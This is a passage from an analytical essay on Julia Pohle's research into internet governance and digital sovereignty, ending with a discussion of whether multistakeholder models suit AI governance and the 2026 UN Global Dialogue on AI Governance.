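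That is a little like the platform that members of the first WGEC discussed in 2014. Evidence that the idea passed from one to the other would be the best support yet for Pohle's view of what such groups produce. The resemblance alone is weak evidence, because a place for governments to talk is an obvious compromise between creating a new UN body and changing nothing.

### Power outside the room

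Much as she did in her thesis, Pohle treats power as something that participants create in their dealings with each other, which lets her study it without appealing to "external economic forces, political interests or geopolitical tensions". She does find some power among the participants: the Iranian delegate used his speaking rights more than others did, experts from capitals had more influence than Geneva diplomats, and members could ignore the survey without consequence.

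Hill (2018), in *Analysis Of The Working Group On Enhanced Cooperation on Public Policy Issues*, offers an explanation for why the people at the extremes of the second group refused to move. Defenders of the existing arrangements did not want a report that mentioned new mechanisms, and their critics did not want one that left them out, so both sides preferred no report. Hill adds that the defenders were meanwhile taking internet issues such as spam to the World Trade Organization, where negotiations are neither transparent nor inclusive. He is hardly neutral, as a former senior official of the ITU and a member of the JustNet Coalition, which also opposed the NETmundial Initiative. But if he is right, some governments could accept a deadlock in Geneva because they could negotiate elsewhere, and this might not be apparent from a transcript of the meetings.

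The deadlock also favored one side. Without agreement on a new body, the existing arrangements continue, so the people who said that nothing new was needed got what they wanted, and they got it again in 2018. Pohle writes that no coalition managed to prevail over the others, but this is true only in the sense that there was no agreed text. That one side gained from the lack of agreement is a more serious objection to the article than the vagueness of its achievements. Actor-network theory would have allowed Pohle to follow the delegates back to their ministries or into trade talks, but she kept to the group and its immediate surroundings.

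### Three interviews

Pohle drew on documents, online observation and interviews with members and observers. She cites three phone interviews from 2014, with Kaspar, Kovacs and Avri Doria, who had reported on the group's meetings. None of them was a government delegate. Kaspar, who worked for Global Partners Digital, was one of the two observers who sorted the survey responses. She is also Pohle's source for which governments were most active and for the remark about the Iranian delegate. Doria and Kovacs are the sources for the claim that some members ignored the survey.

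They may well be right about that. But a delegate who set the responses aside could have answered that the 69 respondents were self-selected and represented nobody, and the article includes no interview that gives a delegate the chance to reply. For her thesis, Pohle required a second source for what interviewees told her, but several of the article's statements about how governments behaved each cite only one interview.

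She says that her findings are selective. The article's main purpose is to introduce a combination of methods, and she refers readers to her 2014 report on the ten-year review of the summit for a fuller account. An academic association for media and communication research funded that project with support from the Open Society Foundations, according to the Internet Democracy Project's *Mapping the WSIS+10 review process*. Because she chose her examples to illustrate the method, they can show that it finds things other methods miss, such as the sorting of the survey, but not how often such things happen or how much they affect the result. Some of this could be checked. The first WGEC's meetings had live transcripts, so a researcher with access to them could count how often each delegate spoke and compare the draft recommendations with the categories that Kaspar and Dickinson drew up.

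## Does the model still hold for the internet, and could it serve for AI?

The deadlock over enhanced cooperation left ICANN and the IGF unchanged, but governments could still make rules at home, and many did. Pohle and Santaniello (2024), in *From multistakeholderism to digital sovereignty*, argue that this pursuit of digital sovereignty increasingly challenges the multistakeholder model. By their account, the model began in technical coordination and standard-setting, but since the early 2000s it had been the reference point for governing the internet across borders, far beyond those areas. Some democracies that support the model are also now strengthening state power over digital matters.

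The article applies the idea of discourse coalitions, which Pohle had used for the WGEC, to the whole history of power struggles over the internet. Hajer had two tests for whether a way of describing a problem dominates a field: people must use its terms to be taken seriously, and institutions must work by it. Multistakeholderism did well on both tests in the decade after Tunis. ICANN and the IGF sorted their participants into stakeholder groups, and even the founders of the NETmundial Initiative had to defend their plan in multistakeholder terms.

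### Why democracies took up digital sovereignty

In *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty*, Pohle, Nanni and Santaniello (2025) argue that the growing popularity of digital sovereignty was most visible in 2016. That year Donald Trump won the US presidency with a protectionist agenda that included banning selected Chinese technology companies from the American market. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also binds organisations outside the EU, and China adopted a Cybersecurity Law with provisions on protecting data and keeping it in the country.

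None of these governments needed ICANN or the IGF for this. A Kenyan company that sells to customers in Germany has to follow the GDPR, which the European Parliament and the EU's member governments wrote. The company could have lobbied them, but it had no formal role in writing the law.

In her written statement to the German parliament's digital committee, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für den Ausschuss für Digitales des Deutschen Bundestages*, Pohle (2023) describes two pressures behind such measures. One is the contest for technological supremacy, above all between the United States and China. The other is the power of a few American and Chinese companies over markets, public debate and access to everyday goods. She thinks these companies increasingly take over tasks that belong to states. Since voters can't remove a foreign company's board the way they can remove a government, a democracy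 can want more control without wanting to censor anyone.

In the same statement, Pohle places digital sovereignty between control by others and complete self-sufficiency. In Germany the term also covers individuals' control over their own data and devices, which needs different policies from a state's control over its networks. Pohle and Thiel concluded in 2020 that digital sovereignty is more a discursive practice than a legal or organisational concept, meaning that politicians use the phrase to justify measures, but it doesn't specify what a court or an engineer should do. In *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty* (2023), Pohle asks whether the turn to digital sovereignty reflects a loss of belief in the promises of the "free and open internet". She has also kept some distance from the slogan. re:publica's programme for May 2026 lists her as co-host of a session called "Digitale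 Souveränität: Das Bullshit Bingo".

Pohle and Santaniello treat the "new discursive order" in their subtitle as an open question and examine conditions that could strengthen or weaken it. The vagueness of digital sovereignty probably does both. "Enhanced cooperation" was vague too, and the WGEC failed because its members had to agree on one meaning. Supporters of digital sovereignty don't have to agree, because each government can write its own version into law. Vagueness therefore makes the idea easy to spread but hard to turn into common rules, particularly when one state's law reaches into another's territory, as the GDPR does.

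Pohle told the Bundestag that European countries find it ever harder to explain why China's efforts at control are less proportionate than their own rules for online platforms, which also combine market regulation with geopolitical aims. She still regards Chinese policy as clearly more authoritarian, especially towards information. In *Neue Weltordnung, alte Ordnungspolitik*, Steer, Pohle and Thüer (2025) question how the European Commission's promise of a values-based digital policy fits with geopolitical competition. In *Souveränität in Partnerschaften*, Pohle and Steer (2025) call the EU's attempt to combine global cooperation with technological self-determination a difficult balancing act.

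In *Centrality and power* (2022), Pohle and Voelsen use network theory to describe how governments and private companies both try to reshape the internet to expand and entrench their power. They find that power is spreading to more actors while new points of central control emerge. An account in which states simply take the internet back from its stakeholders would leave out these new points of control.

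### What the permanent IGF shows

Multistakeholderism passed Hajer's institutional test again when the UN General Assembly made the IGF permanent in December 2025. But governments gave up little by agreeing, because the Forum cannot bind them and a state can keep its own data laws while the meetings continue.

A better sign of a forum's authority is whether governments bring new problems to it. In August 2025, four months before it made the IGF permanent, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, although the IGF already had a policy network on AI. Governments may have had good reasons for a new forum, such as getting more attention for AI from ministers, but they didn't treat the IGF as the obvious place for the subject.

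Some of the 2026 reform proposals deal with the consequences. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026*, published by the .de domain operator DENIC, reports a recommendation that the IGF coordinate with the AI Dialogue and other UN processes to avoid duplicating work. Participants at EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, proposed "non-voting liaisons" between the IGF's 40-member advisory group and the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI. The liaisons would help the two bodies keep each other informed but would give the IGF no say over AI policy. DENIC says it is still unclear how the coordination will work in practice.

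The evidence is mixed on Hajer's other test, which concerns vocabulary. EuroDIG's *European Approaches to Digital Sovereignty*, a set of messages from the 2026 meeting, describes Europe's dependence on outside technology as a strategic vulnerability and says Europe should "self-determine" its digital future, but it also insists on openness and "multistakeholder values". People at a multistakeholder forum now apparently need to use both vocabularies to be taken seriously. That fits Pohle and Santaniello's description of a dialectic between the two better than it would fit one replacing the other.

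ICANN's position is stronger, because everyone still depends on its list of domain name endings. A government can pass a data protection law without changing that list. So the multistakeholder model still holds for the technical task it began with, but the case for using it for everything else online has become much weaker.

### Different rules for different layers

In her statement to the Bundestag, Pohle makes a proposal that fits this division. She says Germany could reconcile Europe's emphasis on sovereignty with the multistakeholder principle at ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers write internet standards, by distinguishing between the layers of the internet. In her view, the global infrastructure "can and should" be managed on different principles from those used to regulate the data that flows over it or commercial services.

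A website with an .xxx address involves all three layers. ICANN approved the .xxx ending. Data protection law determines what the site may do with its visitors' data, and laws on online services determine whether it must check their age or remove illegal videos. Pohle doesn't say which principles apply to which layer. But she offers the distinction partly to answer American concerns about European sovereignty, so she presumably means to keep the multistakeholder model for the infrastructure and give states more say over the other two layers.

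The proposal is open to much the same objection she and Musiani raised against the Tunis division of roles. Dividing by layer is more flexible, because it doesn't have to reserve any layer for states or companies. But someone still has to decide which layer a dispute belongs to, and the parties will disagree about that when the answer determines who settles the dispute.

Pohle also writes that Germany should involve companies, researchers and civil society groups such as the Chaos Computer Club systematically, not only through occasional broad consultations. It should also help non-state participants from the Global South take part in international policy forums and standards bodies. At the time, at least five German ministries shared responsibility for international digital policy, and she complained that outsiders could not easily see who was representing Germany where. These recommendations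 address her older complaint about representation more directly than the layers do, because they concern access and support for those who are missing.

The statement does not mention AI, although Pohle wrote it almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. Searches for other statements by her on how to govern AI found none. Any conclusion about AI drawn from her work is therefore an inference, and she may not share it.

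### Which layer does AI resemble?

The internet's early coordinators could work without governments because they were solving a problem that everyone wanted solved. GISWatch's *The role of governments in policy and regulation in the digital sphere* reports that parliaments and diplomatic conferences played no part in creating the internet's basic protocol or its domain name system. The engineer Jon Postel assigned country domain endings to trusted managers in more than 100 countries by informal agreement. Anyone who refused to use the common system would have been harder to reach, so there was little need to force people to use it.

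AI has some problems of this kind. For AI agents from different companies to interact, their developers need common technical formats. A body of engineers and companies could write these formats, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force writes internet standards. Developers would follow a good standard because it would make their own products more useful.

Most disputes about AI are different because a company can train and sell a model without any other company's agreement, and it stays connected to the rest of the world even if it tests the model less carefully than its competitors do. It may also save money and reach the market first. A voluntary safety agreement therefore lacks the built-in incentive that keeps ICANN's list in common use. In this respect AI resembles the commercial services in Pohle's scheme, and its use of personal data belongs with her data flows. On the reading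 above, states would decide more in both areas.

AI also depends on infrastructure, but of a different kind from what Postel managed. FEPS's *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era* (2026), from a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, argues that control over chips, cloud computing, networks and algorithms now determines who sets the rules. Postel gave away control of the country endings, whereas the owner of a data centre usually keeps control and rents out capacity. Developers who let anyone download their models spread power, and Pohle recommended public money for open source software for a related reason, to ease economic rivalry between states. But a downloaded model still needs chips to run, which resembles the pattern of more actors and new points of control that she and Voelsen found.

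So a model built on voluntary technical coordination suits only a small part of AI governance. This doesn't rule out multistakeholder discussion of the rest, since the IGF never coordinated anything technical and the new UN forum is much closer to the IGF than to ICANN.

### The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the opening that it gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time (ITU, 2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), written earlier, gives 2,200 participants from over 100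 countries, possibly a preliminary count. The figure for organisations combines industry, civil society, academia, engineers and international bodies, so it is little help in judging whether the companies that build the most capable models attended.

The most important government, the United States, largely stayed away from the UN Dialogue. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) describe it as outside the Dialogue or peripheral to it, and call its absence an important political signal. In 2014, Pohle and Musiani objected that the United States held a privileged position in internet governance institutions. In AI, it can influence the industry without taking part in the Dialogue. By contrast, the White House accord of September 2026 was between one government and AI companies.

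Governments had more speaking time in the plenary than everyone else. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the governmental part lasted two hours and the multistakeholder part one. If everyone had spoken, each of the 163 delegations would have had about 44 seconds and each organisation less than four. Participants could also speak in thematic sessions, but some of these ran at the same time, so a small organisation could not follow everything.

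The consultations beforehand were more balanced. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society supplied the largest share. Just over half of the UN's member states are in Asia and Africa, so this is roughly proportional, and much closer to proportional than the attendance at the IGF in Norway. This suggests that a cheap way of taking part reduces the Western overrepresentation that Pohle criticised. Yet Aneja and Gupta say it is unclear how, and how far, the suggestions will affect anything, which was also a problem with the WGEC's survey.

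States set the rules of the Dialogue. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and draft a summary. The first co-chairs were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. They must take earlier summaries and stakeholders' contributions into account, but only governments take part in reaching agreement. The Dialogue does not cover AI for military purposes.

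CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* shows that an earlier draft would have had governments negotiate a declaration. In the final resolution, governments replaced these negotiations with consultations. A purely intergovernmental process might therefore not have produced stronger rules either.

What came out of Geneva was a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

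- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Unequal computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The four areas of convergence are as easy to endorse as the characteristics that the second WGEC agreed on. None of them covers what safeguards developers should adopt or who should check them, even though safe and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes. The scientific panel also presented its first report at the meeting and, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

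### Should AI companies have a seat?

Supporters of multistakeholder AI governance mostly want to open up bodies in which states decide. Global Partners Digital's *Opening Multilateralism* (2025) argues that governments increasingly negotiate digital rules in multilateral forums, and that these forums need the expertise of other groups to produce legitimate and lasting rules for AI. The organisation values participation both in itself and as a way to get better results. The IGF's policy network on AI asked for more in its submission to the Dialogue (PNAI, 2026). It wanted stakeholders from developing countries to shape priorities and contribute to decisions, rather than only be represented, and to have access to the money and training needed to carry those decisions out.

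The Global Network Initiative and a research centre at the National Law University Delhi run MAP-AI, which works for broader participation in AI governance. The group met in Geneva right after the Dialogue. Participants asked for more openness about how the organisers set the agenda and used submissions, and for commitments such as red lines that AI developers must not cross. The wider programme of 8 July drew 180 people, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). The people making these requests already believed in participation, so the requests are better evidence of what was missing in Geneva than of whether participation would improve the rules.

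Bot Populi's *rescuing our common agenda from the post democratic abyss* makes the opposing case, criticising multistakeholderism for letting those with an interest in a subject help govern it without the usual democratic procedures. This is a serious objection for AI, because a company with billions of dollars invested in a model has an enormous interest in the rules, while someone who loses a job because of the model may not know that a consultation is taking place. Treating both as stakeholders makes the company's influence look more legitimate than lobbying would.

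Aneja and Gupta support a larger role for civil society but think the Dialogue's form falls short. They credit it with bringing concerns about concentrated power, long confined to campaigners and critical academics, into a high-level UN forum. Pohle would probably recognise that as a discursive achievement. But Aneja and Gupta argue, in effect, that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms, and that another forum adds little unless someone has to act. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need discussion from well-documented harms, and to use the evidence of those harms to develop mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits for companies and governments. The UN has no authority to enforce such limits by itself, so they also want it to give regulators and civil society practical tools, such as procurement standards and incident-reporting systems.

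Much of the disagreement depends on whether stakeholders would only give advice or also share in the decision. AI companies know things about their models that regulators need, and rules written without them could easily miss the real risks. But they can provide that knowledge without a vote, and the power to block rules would give them a veto over their own regulation. At ICANN, domain registries also help make the rules that govern them, but the stakes there are usually lower, and the registries at least depend on a common system.

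The experience of the WGEC suggests a modest remedy for civil society and poorer countries. Whoever drafts the text could be required to publish a response to the main proposals, with reasons for rejecting any of them. The 2025 resolution does not require this. It does encourage donors to pay for travel from developing countries and to make their contributions public, which would help people reach New York in 2027.
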